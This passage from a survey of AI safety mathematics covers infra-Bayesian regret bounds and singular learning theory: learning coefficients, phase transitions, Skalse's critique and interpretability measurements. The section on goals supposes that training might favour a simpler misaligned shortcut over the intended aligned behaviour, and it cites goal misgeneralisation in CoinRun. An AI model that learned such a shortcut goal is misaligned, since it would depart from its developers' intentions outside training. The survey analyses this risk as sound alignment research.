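leaving out logarithmic factors and a term that hardly grows with N. D_Z is the number of dimensions needed to describe the hypotheses, and D_W is the number of linear conditions that each one places on the outcomes. R is a kind of condition number, which measures how strongly small errors can grow in a calculation. σ is the sine of the angle at which a credal set meets the boundary of the space of all distributions. If the angle is shallow, a small error about the hypothesis can change its worst case a great deal. Kosoy also proved lower bounds showing that any bound of this form must depend on both R and σ.

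Regret grows even more slowly, like the logarithm of N, if two hypotheses' predictions for an arm differ by at least some minimum gap whenever mistaking one hypothesis for the other would make the learner choose that arm over a better one. But the bound has large coefficients, which make it uninformative for short runs. For a repeated game in which each side has three moves, it contains a factor of 9^(17/3), or about 255,000, divided by the gap.

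The thesis also revealed a problem with hypotheses like "this arm pays at least 0.85", which the defence of worst-case choice relied on. The theorem covers only hypotheses that impose equations, such as a fixed expected number of trips. Kosoy constructed examples that come close to inequalities, with a continuous range of arms in D dimensions, and showed that regret in them must grow roughly like N^((D−3)/(D−1)). When D is 21, that is N^0.9. Older methods can handle a small number of separate arms, so the problem does not affect the two-armed slot machine. But with infinitely many arms, learning from guaranteed minimum rewards can be extremely slow.

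### Which partial models can an agent learn?

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, drop the linear structure and ask which classes of partial models are learnable. In their framework, the learner chooses an action a, observes o, and receives a reward r(a, o) between 0 and 1. A model M maps each action a to a convex set M(a) of distributions over observations. An environment is consistent with M if it always draws the observation from some distribution in M(a). The choice of distribution can be arbitrary and can depend on the whole history.

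Let f^M(a) be the lowest expected reward that M allows for action a. The regret of a learner over T rounds, against the model M, is

max over environments consistent with M of [T · max_a f^M(a) − expected total reward].

This is the same regret against a hypothesis that Kosoy uses to defend worst-case choice, measured in the least favourable environment that M allows. A self-driving car's model might predict the physics of other cars well but leave open what individual drivers decide.

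This standard is lenient, because a learner can meet it with poor rewards if no true model in the class guarantees better ones. The usual, stricter standard for changing environments compares the learner with the best fixed policy in hindsight. However, earlier work had shown that regret by that standard can grow exponentially with episode length in environments of this type.

The analysis depends on a quantity called the decision-estimation coefficient, which other researchers had introduced for ordinary probabilistic models. Suppose the learner currently believes M̄ and chooses its actions at random from a distribution p. A rival model is troublesome if it promises much more reward than the learner is getting but predicts almost the same observations for the actions the learner is trying. The coefficient is the largest shortfall that such a rival can hide when the learner chooses p as well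 as possible. In one classical version it is

min over p, max over M of { max_a f^M(a) − E_{a∼p}[f^M(a)] }, subject to E_{a∼p}[D²(M̄(a), M(a))] ≤ ε²,

where D is the Hellinger distance, a measure of how different two distributions are. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common.

A safe has 10,000 possible codes, only one of which opens it. A learner believes that no code works and tries codes uniformly at random. This belief and the rival model "the code is 4711" predict different results on only one try in 10,000, so the average squared distance between them is 0.0001. When ε is at least 0.01, the rival model counts as hard to distinguish, and the coefficient is close to 1. The coefficient falls only when ε is smaller, which corresponds to giving the learner enough rounds to try most of the codes.

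Appel and Kosoy changed this definition in two main ways. They made the distance one-sided, because a vague model can fit data from a precise one but not the reverse. For example, data from a coin that lands heads 60% of the time will never refute "the chance of heads is between 50% and 70%". They also replaced the sharp cutoff at ε² with a gradual one, so a model at twice the permitted squared distance still counts at half weight.

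Their learner combines this coefficient with an estimator that works like a prediction market. Each model is a bettor, and the market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the odds stayed inconsistent with a true model for long, that model's bettor would end up with more than the total wealth, which is impossible, so the odds must become consistent with every true model. For a million models and a 1% chance of failure, the total inaccuracy is at most about 19, however long the learner runs. An extra, pessimistic bettor profits when the market overestimates rewards. Without it, the market could keep predicting 0.9 for an arm whose reward is always 0.8, because both figures fit the true model "at least 0.7".

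The resulting theorem bounds regret by 2T times the coefficient, plus the estimator's total overestimate of reward and a small allowance for failure. The value of ε is the square root of the estimator's inaccuracy divided by T, so it shrinks as T grows.

### Power-law learnability

Appel and Kosoy call a class of models learnable, in the power-law sense, if some algorithm keeps regret over T rounds below a constant multiple of T^p, for some p less than 1, against every model in the class. With regret of order T^0.9, the average loss per round shrinks like T^−0.1, so halving it takes about a thousand times as many rounds. Regret of order T/ln T also brings the average loss to zero, but too slowly to meet this definition.

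The class is learnable if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε and there is an estimator whose errors grow more slowly than T. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, no algorithm can learn the class in this sense. The coefficient therefore characterises power-law learnability, but it does not give the best exponent. For example, when the coefficient shrinks like the square root of ε, the upper bound on regret is of order T^(3/4), ignoring estimation error, but the lower bound is of order T^(1/2).

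### A bound for reinforcement learning

The same framework covers reinforcement learning in episodes, because an "action" can be a policy for a whole episode and the "observation" everything that happens in it. The environment has S states and A actions, and each episode lasts H steps. A robust model specifies a set of possible distributions over the next state and reward, rather than just one. Over T episodes, Appel and Kosoy obtain regret of order

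H · √(S³AT),

against the best earlier bound, which was of order

H² · ∛(SAT²).

The two bounds use different reward scales. Appel and Kosoy assume that an episode's guaranteed reward is at most 1, whereas the earlier work did not, which accounts for one of its factors of H. With that factor removed, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller once T exceeds S⁷A. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, that is 40 million episodes. Without the correction, the threshold would be S⁷A/H⁶, or only 40 episodes, which makes the new bound look better than it is. On the same scale, the bounds allow the following average losses per episode.

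| Episodes | New bound | Earlier bound, rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| 40 million | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 billion | 0.01 | 0.02 |

An average loss of 1 means losing everything the learner could have guaranteed, so in this example the new bound puts no useful limit on the loss for the first 400,000 episodes. Its advantage is a better exponent of T, which matters in very long runs. Doubling the number of states multiplies the crossing point by 128.

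The algorithm is not computationally efficient, and the theorem limits only the number of episodes the learner needs, not the computation between them. Appel and Kosoy leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret proportional to √T with a coefficient polynomial in H, S and A. Such an algorithm exists for the closely related case of two-player zero-sum games, but it requires the learner to see its opponent's moves, which makes little sense when the opponent stands for whatever the learner cannot predict.

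For linear bandits, the new method improves on the thesis by making regret grow in proportion to the dimension of the hypothesis class, as in the classical theory, rather than to its square.

### Predicting several answers at once

A related result drops actions and rewards and looks only at prediction. Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, lets both hypotheses and predictions be sets of labels. The laws of physics, for instance, determine which positions a car could reach in the next second but not what its driver will do. A prediction α for the situation x is correct if

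y ∈ α ⊆ h*(x),

where y is the label that actually occurs and h* is the true hypothesis. The learner can therefore err by leaving out what happens or by including something that the true hypothesis rules out.

Kosoy proved that every class of hypotheses falls into one of three groups, according to whether the smallest number of mistakes a learner can guarantee over N rounds is constant, grows like √N up to logarithmic factors, or grows in proportion to N. Ordinary prediction has no middle group. Ambiguity can make learning much harder, because the learner sees which label occurred but never finds out that a prediction was too vague. With 1,024 ordinary hypotheses, a good learner makes at most 10 mistakes, but some classes of 1,024 ambiguous hypotheses can force 1,023. Unlike most of the agenda, the paper assumes realizability, though only in the weak sense that the true set-valued hypothesis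 is in the class.

### The first working agent

Aryal and colleagues implemented part of the theory in work accepted for a 2026 reinforcement learning workshop. Their agent handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no states. Infradistributions are usually infinite sets, but the agent stores only the corner points that can affect a worst case, much as one can describe a polygon by its corners. When it used a single affine measure instead of a set, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four ordinary bandit problems.

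In a test of Knightian uncertainty, one arm paid 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Both probabilities could change before every pull. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, so in the worst case it lost 0.3 per pull compared with the better choice. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and one that chose the first arm could lose 0.5 per pull. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

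A more revealing test added a trap. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but in "risky" worlds the first arm could also give a loss of 1,000. The reported figures are consistent with a 1% chance of this loss per pull and runs of 100 pulls. The infra-Bayesian agent treated the type of world as Knightian uncertainty and used ordinary probabilities for which arm was more likely to give a reward.

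When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 9.6, the regret from a single pull of the trapped arm, and suffered a catastrophe in 4% of runs. A Bayesian agent that correctly expected 99% of worlds to be risky did equally well. A Bayesian agent that expected only 1% to be risky had a median regret of 609.6 and a catastrophe rate of 65%. Thompson sampling, a standard method of exploring at random, hardly helped. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent chose the worse arm almost every time, so its median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior.

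These results depend heavily on the priors. The better-paying arm gains 0.4 per pull in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one, so a Bayesian who knows which arm this is will avoid it if they think the chance of a risky world is above 4%. The test shows the danger of a confident and badly mistaken prior, but a moderately cautious Bayesian would have avoided that danger.

The Newcomb experiment tested only the decision rule. With a perfect predictor, the agent earned 10 per round, compared with 1 for always taking both boxes.

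The agent is still far from handling sequential environments, in which an action changes the situation the agent faces next. In a bandit problem, it can summarise its history by counting the pulls and rewards for each arm, because their order doesn't matter. Once actions have lasting effects, it has to keep track of the order, and with two actions and two observations per step there are about a trillion possible histories after 20 steps. Aryal and colleagues also wrote a separate world model for each type of problem. They leave multi-step decisions, continuous states and large hypothesis classes to future work, some of which they say is under way. The agenda does have a regret bound for sequential problems, but without an efficient algorithm.

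### The unfinished mathematics

The bound for reinforcement learning grows with the number of states. An environment described by thirty yes-or-no facts has about a billion states, and the bound would then guarantee nothing for more than 10²⁷ episodes. People learn faster because the world's regularities consist of parts that recur. Someone who understands doors doesn't have to learn about them again in every building. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy proposes a compositional learning theory to explain how algorithms can exploit such structure and so need exponentially less data and computation. Of the agenda's unfinished parts, this one bears most directly on today's neural networks. Kosoy thinks it may explain why deep learning generalises as it does, or lead to competing algorithms with strong guarantees.

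Another part concerns metacognitive agents, which reason about their own thinking. Such an agent could be uncertain about something that follows from what it already knows, such as whether a very large number is prime, and decide whether working it out is worth the effort. Kosoy expects this theory to cover symbolic reasoning and learning how to learn, and to give a formal account of self-improving systems.

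She also hopes it will explain how an agent can deal with irreversible mistakes. The existing bounds do not cover such mistakes, because a bandit learner has the same arms after a bad choice, and every episode in the reinforcement learning result starts from the same state. Even in the trap experiment, a catastrophe reduces the agent's reward but lets it continue. An agent has to recognise a real trap without trying it, so the usual method of discarding hypotheses after disappointing results does not help. This is the most serious gap for alignment, because the disasters that researchers most want to prevent are permanent.

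The remaining part is a theory of several agents. Agents cannot all hold full models of one another, which is known as the grain of truth problem, and Kosoy hopes that partial models can avoid this problem. The existing bounds already cover zero-sum games, where planning for the worst case makes sense. They are much weaker when agents would gain by cooperating. For example, if two friends must choose separately between two cafés, each can guarantee only an even chance of meeting, by tossing a coin. If one of them always goes to the same café, the other can learn this and do better. But if both are learning, each one's habits depend on the other's, and low regret alone does not ensure that they ever settle on the same café.

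## Singular learning theory and its claims about training

Singular learning theory starts from models like neural networks, whereas Kosoy hopes to reach deep learning from a general theory of agents. It concerns which of the many solutions that fit the training data a network is likely to learn. Watanabe and his students developed it over more than two decades as a theory of Bayesian statistics. The mathematician Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus and their colleagues have applied it to alignment.

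### From data to behaviour

*You Are What You Eat*, which Murfet and Hoogland wrote with six others, describes how training data affect a model's behaviour. The data determine the shape of the loss landscape. The landscape influences which internal structures form during training, and those structures determine what the model does with new inputs. Developers choose the data and see the behaviour, but they understand little about the steps in between.

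Tests on familiar inputs can't fill this gap, and reading the parameters may not help either. Watanabe (2024) points out in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework* that individual parameters have no unique role in models of this kind, so checking them cannot show whether a model has learned what its designer intended.

Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, compares AI development to the early history of steam power. Engineers built working engines by tinkering, but as they raised pressures and temperatures, accidents killed people, and engineers came to need thermodynamics to make engines safe. The analogy is a reason to want some theory of training, but whether singular learning theory is the right one depends on the mathematics.

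### Why neural networks are singular

Classical statistics mostly studies regular models. In a regular model, different parameter values give different predictions, and a small change to the parameters in any direction changes the predictions at a nonzero rate. A straight line with an adjustable slope and height is regular. Its average loss is bowl-shaped around the best parameters, and as data accumulate, a Bayesian's beliefs about the parameters approach a bell curve over the bottom of the bowl.

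A model that breaks either condition is singular, and neural networks break both. One of the smallest networks multiplies its input x by a weight w₁ and then by a weight w₂. The output is w₁w₂x, so the settings (2, 3) and (1, 6) both give 6x, as does every other point on the curve w₁w₂ = 6. If the correct output is always 0, the best settings form two crossing lines, because either weight can take any value as long as the other is 0. At the crossing, where both weights are 0, changing one weight leaves the function the same, but changing both does not.

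Large networks have similar freedoms. In many of them, doubling the weights into a neuron and halving the weights out of it doesn't change the network's output. Statisticians could work around this redundancy if it were the only kind, because it is present almost everywhere. In the interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (Filan, 2024), Murfet says the interesting redundancies are those that differ between solutions. For example, if a network has four neurons and a solution needs only three, the fourth can have outgoing weights of 0 and any incoming weights. A solution that uses all four neurons doesn't have this freedom.

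A bell curve is therefore the wrong shape for beliefs about a network's parameters, because the beliefs spread out along valleys of equally good settings. Classical measures of complexity also fail, because they count every parameter, including those that make no difference.

### The learning coefficient

Watanabe's measure of complexity depends on how much room there is around a solution. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks towards zero,

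V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, m is a whole number called the multiplicity, and c is a constant. The loss is the average over the whole data distribution rather than over one training set. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defined the version for a single solution, the LLC. A low LLC means the volume shrinks slowly, so many settings near the solution are almost as good.

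With one parameter and a loss of w², the settings with loss at most ε run from −√ε to √ε. Their volume is 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. A loss of w⁴ is flatter near its minimum, so the volume is 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. In a regular model with two parameters and a loss like w₁² + w₂², these settings fill a disc of area πε, so λ is 1.

The network with output w₁w₂x has a loss proportional to w₁²w₂² when the correct output is 0. With the constant of proportionality set to 1, the loss is at most ε when the product of the weights lies between −√ε and √ε. In the square where both weights run from −1 to 1, these settings fill a cross-shaped region of area 2√ε · (2 − log ε). The exponent of ε is 1/2, and the logarithm makes the multiplicity 2.

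| Loss | λ | m | Shrinkage of the volume when ε falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1/2 | 1 | 10-fold |
| w⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 3.2-fold |
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1 | 100-fold |
| w₁²w₂² | 1/2 | 2 | 5.9-fold |

When the loss is a sum of squares, the coefficient λ is half the number of squares, so a model with ten parameters has a coefficient of 5 if all ten matter and 4 if only eight do. The coefficient is roughly the number of extra bits of information needed to halve an already small error. Lau and colleagues prove that it stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates, so rewriting the model in other coordinates doesn't change its measured complexity. The coefficient does depend on the data, because the data determine the loss.

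### Free energy and phase transitions

A Bayesian learner gives each parameter setting w a weight proportional to its prior probability times e^(−nLₙ(w)), where n is the number of examples and Lₙ is the average loss on them. The weights, rescaled to sum to 1, make up the posterior. The free energy of a region of parameter space is minus the logarithm of its total weight, so the region with the lowest free energy holds most of the posterior. Watanabe proved that around a solution w*, under certain technical conditions,

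F ≈ n · Lₙ(w*) + λ · log n,

with natural logarithms and smaller terms left out. The first term penalises inaccuracy. The second arises because n examples can rule out settings whose loss is more than about 1/n above the minimum. The remaining volume is about n^(−λ), and minus its logarithm is λ log n. For a regular model with d parameters, λ is d/2 and the formula reduces to a standard criterion for choosing between statistical models.

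The first term grows in proportion to n and the second far more slowly, so the balance between them shifts as data accumulate. Suppose that a simple solution has a loss 0.01 higher than a complex one, and that its coefficient is lower by 10. The free energy of the simple solution minus that of the complex one is

0.01n − 10 log n.

The two are equal when n/log n = 1,000, which happens at about n = 9,100. The posterior favours the simple solution by about 19,000 to 1 with 8,000 examples, and the complex one by about 2,700 to 1 with 10,000. This shift of nearly all the probability from one region to another after a modest amount of extra data is called a phase transition, by analogy with physics. A regular model has only one bowl and one coefficient, so its posterior just narrows as n grows.

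The omitted terms include a constant that depends on how much prior probability each region has, and a difference of 10 in that constant would move the transition by roughly 1,100 examples. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) consider predictions more reliable when the transition occurs at large n, where small errors in the coefficients and constants have less effect.

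### Estimating the coefficient in a trained network

Exact coefficients are very hard to derive. Lau and colleagues instead estimate them from how quickly the loss rises when a trained network is disturbed. Their procedure starts at the trained parameters w* and takes many small steps nearby. Each step follows the gradient on a small batch of data, adds random noise, and pulls the parameters back towards w*. This sampling method, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, costs about as much per step as ordinary training. The estimate is

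(n / log n) × (average loss at the sampled points − loss at w*).

The formula is easiest to check for a bowl-shaped loss. At the noise level the method uses, each direction in which the loss grows quadratically raises the average loss by log n/(2n). Multiplying by n/log n gives 1/2 per direction, which is the correct value. If n is 10,000 and the loss rises by 0.023 on average, the estimate is 25, the same as for a regular model with 50 parameters. Researchers can also measure the complexity of a single component by freezing the rest of the network and disturbing only that component.

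The best check on the method comes from deep linear networks, which extend the w₁w₂x example to many layers of weights. The mathematician Miki Aoyagi had worked out their exact coefficients, and Lau and colleagues' estimates matched them closely in networks with up to 100 million parameters. Murfet told Filan that this surprised him, because nobody can accurately sample the full posterior of a model that size. He suspects that the coefficient depends on a coarse feature of the posterior that even a crude sampler can detect.

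Deep linear networks lack some of the redundancies of real ones, though, and Murfet said researchers had "basically no idea" whether the values for language models were accurate. He trusted changes in the estimate more than its absolute level. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that no theorem guarantees the sampler will converge, and that tuning it without known values can take a lot of work. The paper's method gives exact answers, but only for models with two parameters. The formula for the estimate also assumes that w* is a local minimum. If training stopped too early, the sampler may find settings with lower loss, and the estimated complexity can be negative.

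### The objection from gradient descent

The theorems describe a Bayesian posterior, which weighs every possible parameter setting, whereas gradient descent follows a single path from one starting point. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, justify working with the posterior by saying that Bayesian learning is the best understood way of training singular models. To apply the results to ordinary training, researchers treat the number of training steps as if it were the number of examples, n. If the posterior moves from simple to complex solutions as n grows, training might do the same as the number of steps grows.

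Murfet told Filan that nobody has justified this step rigorously. Levine (2026) includes a broader version of the problem among the questions for mathematicians in *Math for AI safety*: which of the many algorithms that fit the data does training select? Chen and colleagues distinguish Bayesian transitions, which occur as data accumulate, from dynamical transitions, which are sudden changes during training. They ask whether each dynamical transition has a Bayesian counterpart.

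Skalse (2023), the theory's best-known critic, does not press this objection. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* argues from experiments that gradient descent behaves much like random sampling from the parameter settings that fit the data. A commenter disagreed, noting that networks trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clocks) sometimes memorise the answers even though they can learn the general rule. Another replied that a posterior also gives memorising solutions some weight. The example therefore counts against Skalse's claim only if training finds these solutions more often than the posterior predicts.

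*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) gives a partial mathematical answer. It studies gradient descent with random noise of equal strength in every direction. When the steps are very small, a network that starts at zero loss stays very close to zero loss, but its weights can still drift. In the landscape w₁²w₂², the network wanders along one of the two lines of zero loss. The valley around each line is wider near the crossing, and the noise pushes the network that way. By Larsson's heuristic calculation, it eventually reaches the crossing and stays there. For a much larger class of landscapes, Larsson derives a candidate for the limiting motion in which the network moves towards more singular regions, where a Bayesian posterior would also concentrate.

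Larsson has not proved that the actual process converges to this motion. Real training noise is stronger in some directions than in others. The analysis also requires the loss to be analytic, a strong form of smoothness that is missing in networks with the popular ReLU activation. Because the motion stays at one level of loss, the analysis doesn't cover the exchange of simplicity for accuracy that produces the transition at 9,100 examples.

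Many researchers avoid the problem by making a smaller claim. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the neighbourhood of one point in training as a Bayesian model and uses that model to study the network there. This doesn't require gradient descent to sample from any posterior. But it only measures the solution that training found, and gives up the theory's more ambitious aim of predicting which solution training will find.

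### Skalse's critique

Skalse's main objection concerns generalisation. A polynomial with 500,000 coefficients, fitted to 50,000 data points, will by default predict new points very badly, but a neural network with 500,000 parameters, trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, classifies new images well. Singular learning theory seems to explain the difference, because Watanabe proved that a Bayesian learner's average excess loss on new examples is about λ/n after training on n examples. If λ is 50, 10,000 examples reduce the excess to about 0.005. A regular model with a million parameters would need 100 million examples to reach the same level.

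Skalse replies that a function with a low coefficient isn't necessarily simple. His example is a polynomial whose coefficients are products of several parameters. A commenter was unsure whether this model behaves as he claims, but granted that some model does. A model with a single parameter w and output (1 + w³)x is enough to show it. If the true function is x, the best setting is w = 0, where the loss grows like w⁶ and the learning coefficient λ is 1/6. If the true function is 0, the best setting is w = −1, where the loss grows like (w + 1)² and λ is 1/2. The function x therefore has the lower learning coefficient, even though 0 is the simpler function.

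Murfet answered that the coefficient instead measures how much information it takes to refine an almost correct setting within a given model. He thought the theory was close to explaining how models with so many parameters can generalise at all, but far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. Skalse said this was exactly his criticism. Murfet added that he had met people who wrongly believed the theory had settled the question about neural networks, and that he saw the theory's value in explaining phase transitions and the formation of structure.

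There is an argument that low coefficients do correlate with simple functions in neural networks. When a large network computes a function that a smaller one could compute, it has spare neurons, and this redundancy lowers the coefficient. Skalse thinks the correlation almost certainly exists but regards it as an extra assumption. He would rather study the map from parameters to functions directly, because he thinks random parameter settings are far more likely to produce simple functions than complicated ones. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, responded that such work could count as part of a theory of singular models, though he accepted that the current theory does not provide what many deep learning researchers want.

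Another part of the critique is that the theorems hold in the limit of unlimited data, where older theories already guarantee good generalisation. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* adds that with finite data and very many parameters, the approximation errors could be enormous, and that the theorems need singularities to be exact. A loss of w⁴ + 0.0001w² illustrates the last point. Strictly, its coefficient is 1/2, because the squared term dominates very close to zero, but up to roughly 100 million examples it behaves like w⁴, which has a coefficient of 1/4. Sampling with a smaller dataset would give an estimate near 1/4, which is arguably more useful, but the theorem no longer justifies it. A defender of the theory replied to Skalse that only experiments can show where the formula works, and that it had worked surprisingly well with small samples in small models.

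### What the theory would have to add about goals

To predict goals, the theory would have to establish which of two solutions training favours when both fit the data, and how much data would reverse that preference. The free energy formula gives answers of this form for a posterior. If the losses are equal, the posterior favours the solution with the lower coefficient, and more data strengthen the preference. With a coefficient gap of 10 and 10,000 examples, the odds are 10⁴⁰ to 1. In CoinRun, running right and getting the coin earned the same reward. If running right had the lower coefficient, extra levels of the same type would not have reversed the preference.

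Training might produce a misaligned model even when the data favour the intended solution. *You Are What You Eat* applies the formula to a simple misaligned solution and a complex aligned one with slightly lower loss. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a shortcut that obeys them on most training inputs could have a much lower coefficient. In the numerical example above, a developer who stopped before 9,100 examples would get the shortcut despite specifying the right behaviour perfectly. The paper also warns that compressing a finished model to run on small devices trades accuracy for simplicity, which could further favour the misaligned solution.

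Murfet and his colleagues agree with their critics that the simplest solution isn't necessarily the intended one. They see this as a reason to develop the theory, which could help researchers choose training data. For example, if new examples doubled the loss gap from 0.01 to 0.02, the transition would come at about 4,200 examples instead of 9,100. *Patterning* (2026) pursues this approach, working backwards from a desired internal structure to the data that would produce it.

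Nobody has the inputs needed to do this calculation for a real model. A developer would have to know the rival goals and find parameter settings that produce each one, because the sampling method works only on a network that already exists. In CoinRun, researchers could train one agent of each kind and compare them on the original levels. For a general-purpose assistant, the relevant rival may be a goal nobody has thought of. The estimates would also have to be very accurate. If both coefficients are around 1,000, a 1% error in either is as large as the gap of 10 that decides the outcome.

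The two solutions may also lie far apart in the landscape. Murfet told Filan that in such cases it is hard to predict from the posterior what training will do, because training depends on the landscape as a whole. A single training run may never come near the solution with the lower free energy.

Watanabe's result on generalisation concerns new examples from the same distribution as the training data, so it doesn't address goal misgeneralisation, which appears when the distribution changes. The learning coefficient could help predict which internal structure a network acquires, but researchers would still need to determine what that structure does in situations absent from the training data.

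Learning goals through reinforcement learning raises a further difficulty, because the system's actions affect which data it sees next. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the free energy formula to this setting, replacing loss with regret. This brings the mathematics closer to cases like CoinRun, but the paper still describes the connection between the Bayesian theory and ordinary training as a conjecture.

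## Singular learning theory tested on neural networks

Singular learning theory predicts which solution the posterior should concentrate on for a given amount of data. The strictest test would be to calculate in advance when one solution should replace another, then check whether training switches between them at that point. Researchers have come closest to this in very small models. In larger ones, they mostly use the LLC to describe existing networks, or use related measurements to decide how to change the training data.

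### From toy models to language models

In 2023, Chen and colleagues studied the toy model of superposition, a tiny network that has to store more features than it has dimensions. With two dimensions, some of its solutions place the features at the corners of a regular polygon. The LLCs of these solutions helped explain when the posterior moved from one solution to another as the amount of data increased. Ordinary training also moved between such solutions in sudden steps, with the LLC rising as the loss fell. But the model was small enough for the researchers to describe its solutions mathematically, which nobody can do for a language model.

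Hoogland and colleagues then followed the LLC through the training of a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with two layers and 3 million parameters. They used the LLC curve to divide training into stages, and other tests to find what the model learned in each. It learned common pairs of tokens (words or pieces of words) first, then longer phrases, and later an induction circuit, which completes repeated sequences. If "Ada Lovelace" appears early in a text, the circuit makes "Lovelace" more likely the next time "Ada" appears. The theory had suggested that there would be stages, but not what the model would learn in them.

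In 2024, researchers from the same group used the single-component version of the LLC, called the refined LLC, to separate the two induction heads in the second layer from the other six heads. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the group confirmed this distinction with a simpler method, switching heads off. Switching off the other six, which the group called multigram heads, mainly made the model worse at predicting common sequences of tokens, some of them with gaps.

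Supporters of the theory claimed in 2024 that the estimators had been applied to models with billions of parameters. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) has since reported their use on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Pythia is a family of open language models released with checkpoints, which are copies saved throughout training. But running an estimator on a large model doesn't show that its estimate is accurate, and the best check against exact values was still the one on deep linear networks.

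Compression provides an indirect check on the LLC. A model with a low LLC should be easier to compress, because its parameters don't need to be recorded very precisely. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) proves a version of this for an idealised code, showing that the extra length of the code depends on the LLC as the data grow. Experiments on the Pythia models used several compression methods, including storing each parameter with fewer bits and replacing large tables of parameters with products of smaller ones. The LLC estimates correlated closely with how far the models could be compressed, and in some cases the relation was linear. These results confirm the expected direction, but the theorem concerns the limit of unlimited data and does not give the number of bits that a particular Pythia model can lose.

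### How components respond to data

A susceptibility measures how some property of a network would respond if the training data contained slightly more of something. The direct way to find out is to change the data and train again. Baker and colleagues instead sample parameter settings near the trained network w*, varying one attention head at a time. For each setting w, they record the average loss L(w) and the loss ℓ(w) on one token in its context. The head's susceptibility to that token is

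χ = −Cov[L(w) − L(w*), ℓ(w) − L(w)],

where the covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. It gives the answer without retraining because extra data would change the weight of every nearby setting. Settings that predict the new data badly would lose weight, and settings that predict them well would gain it.

Suppose four sampled settings raise the average loss by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the token's loss exceeds the average by 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The covariance is 0.025, so the susceptibility is −0.025. Damaging this head worsens the prediction of the token more than predictions in general, which suggests that the head helps to predict the token. A positive value suggests that the head makes the token less likely to be predicted, perhaps by favouring a different one.

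Baker and colleagues calculated these values for the 3-million-parameter transformer, using 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets, and looked for the main patterns in the results. The largest pattern separated the beginnings of words from their ends and accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. The second pattern accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4% but separated the heads in the induction circuit from all the others. The same result appeared in four independently trained models. A third pattern partly matched heads that help close brackets.

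Earlier work had already found the induction circuit, so the method recovered a known structure rather than making a new prediction. The main comparison was with the change in loss when a head is switched off. The two measures hardly correlated across tokens, so susceptibilities contain information that the simpler method misses, although this doesn't show that the information is accurate. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) extends the method by grouping tokens with similar susceptibilities. In a Pythia model with 14 million parameters, half the groups matched features that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding concepts inside networks, had identified in a 70-million-parameter model.

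Bayesian influence functions use the same idea to estimate which training examples shaped a particular answer. The classical method divides by the curvature of the loss in every direction. In a singular model that curvature is zero in some directions, so the division is impossible without an approximation. The Bayesian version samples nearby settings of the model's parameters and checks whether the loss on the training example and the loss on the answer rise and fall together.

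*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports that Bayesian influence functions match the best classical methods and work on models with billions of parameters. They are most useful for questions about particular examples, because the classical approximations require heavy computation up front. This practical success is little evidence for singular learning theory, since the covariance formula holds for any Bayesian model, including regular ones. The theory explains why sampling still makes sense when the curvature is zero, and shows that the estimates become correct with enough data.

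### How reliable are the estimates?

All these methods use a sampler that explores parameters near those of a trained network, and its results depend on how researchers tune it. Several studies of grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and much later learns the general rule, show the problem. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) estimated the LLC of one trained model while changing only the sampler. The estimate varied steadily with the logarithm of the localisation strength, the force that pulls samples back towards the trained parameters. The paper notes that theory predicts this, since a weaker pull lets the sampler explore a larger volume. Still, published LLCs are comparable only if the researchers used the same sampler settings.

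Researchers often choose different sampler settings for different experiments. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), the sampler's step size ranged from 0.00001 to 0.003 across five experiments. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* describes a more careful procedure, which rejects settings if the loss spikes or never levels off, or if separate sampler runs level off at different values. The paper leaves the study of this procedure's robustness to future work.

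With a bad setting, the standard sampler can produce plausible but wrong numbers without any obvious warning, according to *From Global to Local* (2025). A newer version that adapts its step size to each parameter gives more consistent results and crashes visibly when its steps are too large. Several of the latest experiments use this version.

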